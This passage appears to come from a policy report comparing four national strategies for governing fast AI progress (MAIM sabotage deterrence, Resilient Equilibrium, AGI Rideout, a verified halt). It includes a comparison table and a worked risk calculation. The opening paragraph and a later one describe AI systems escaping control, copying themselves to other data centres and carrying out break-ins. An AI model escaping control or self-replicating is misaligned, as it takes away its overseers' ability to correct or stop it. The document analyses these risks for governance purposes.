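If an AI system escapes control, sabotage might stop it before it copies itself elsewhere, and its owner might even welcome the help. Once it has copied itself, destroying the original data centre would achieve little. Under MAIM, two governments that had prepared to attack each other would then be trying to cooperate within hours. Resilient Equilibrium addresses this case most directly, with early warning of loss of control and services that can keep running through a cyberattack. Rideout offers some of the same protection, though its countermeasures are aimed at rival states.

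Only MAIM and a halt try to prevent anyone from building the dangerous system, and a halt does so earlier. But a halt could lead countries to neglect resilience if they thought the problem was solved.

Researchers disagree about whether a small disaster would lead to more caution. Tan predicts that a "warning shot" would not slow the race, because each state would still fear coming second. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a frightening incident could slow the race by making loss of control seem worse. The break-ins by escaped American models in 2026 are a weak test. Within months, Washington and Beijing agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, but not to limit research. So far this fits Tan's prediction better, though a disaster that killed many people might have a very different effect.

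### How the designs compare

The table judges MAIM as a threat of sabotage, without the other two parts of *Superintelligence Strategy*.

| Design | Advantage | Escalation | Restraint of states | Restraint of non-state actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAIM | Poor for the leader, because rivals must be able to stop its fastest route | Poor without inspections, because officials may attack on weak evidence | Fair against a visible recursion, poor against gradual or hidden progress | Poor, because terrorists have no large project to sabotage |
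| Resilient Equilibrium | Fair, because investment keeps a country level but not dominant | Good if progress is gradual; a sudden recursion could break the pledges | Poor, because nothing stops a state from starting a recursion | Good, because it protects society and encourages cooperation against terrorists |
| AGI Rideout | Fair, because research continues but protection costs money | Good, because an attack gains less; rivals may still misread the preparations | Poor, because it counters weapons without limiting research | Fair, because resilience limits the damage from an attack |
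| Verified halt | Poor for the leader, because its research stops too | Good while inspections work, poor if enforcement means air strikes | Good if both major powers join early enough | Fair, because it prevents more capable models but cannot recall published ones |

Nobody has tried any of these strategies, and the halt's good ratings in the table depend partly on assuming it is already in force. Establishing a halt may be harder than maintaining it, because China would have to accept a limit while it was behind and the United States would have to give up its lead. AGI Rideout would be easier to start, since the United States could begin most of it immediately without China's agreement.

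### Can governments combine them?

MAIM conflicts most clearly with the two strategies that rely on resilience. Mazarr's strategy and Frelinger and Mueller's would both harden the AI facilities that MAIM requires to be left vulnerable. A government that partly followed both approaches might build defences strong enough to alarm its rival but too weak to stop an attack.

But most resilience measures do not involve AI facilities and do not protect a recursion from sabotage. Backup power for hospitals, safer water systems, disease surveillance and nuclear forces that can survive a first strike would help in most of the five cases, and they are compatible with all four strategies. They might also make the race less intense, since a country that is hard to defeat loses less by coming second.

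The anonymous reviewer of AGI Rideout worries that protection would divert engineers and money from innovation. Writing for RAND, Jackson suggests that this may be the wrong way to judge protection, because the value of AI depends on how much benefit remains after accidents, misuse and disruption. A country could get more from a slightly weaker model that keeps working through a cyberattack than its rival gets from a better one. This argument seems most convincing if progress is gradual, because losing a few months would then matter much less than in a recursion.

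MAIM and a verified agreement can reinforce each other. An agreement would give MAIM a clear red line and inspectors to monitor compliance, while the threat of sabotage would give states a reason to comply. Abecassis's early red lines already combine the two. But enforcement would have to start with mild steps, such as a pause or suspended trade. If every suspected violation led straight to an attack, the combined strategy would keep MAIM's main danger.

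Hardening is also less of a problem under an agreement. Governments could let companies protect data centres that inspectors had checked, while leaving the few sites with highly automated research open to interruption. The two sides would need to agree on this division before anyone began building, because bunkers are difficult to remove.

Without an agreement, the choice between MAIM and Resilient Equilibrium depends on how likely a sudden recursion is. Suppose, purely for illustration, that Resilient Equilibrium leads to 10 units of harm if progress is gradual and 100 if it is sudden, while MAIM leads to 40 and 60. Resilient Equilibrium is then better if the chance of sudden progress is below about 43 percent. Anthropic's twofold acceleration could be one more gradual step or the beginning of something much faster, so it does not show whether the chance is above or below that threshold.

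A government can make this choice in stages. It could start with resilience measures that protect people but not AI projects, seek an agreement with inspections, and delay hardening its largest research sites while talks continue. If the talks fail and AI progress still looks gradual, it can harden those sites later. Protecting them first would be much harder to undo and would make the rival less likely to believe the talks were serious.
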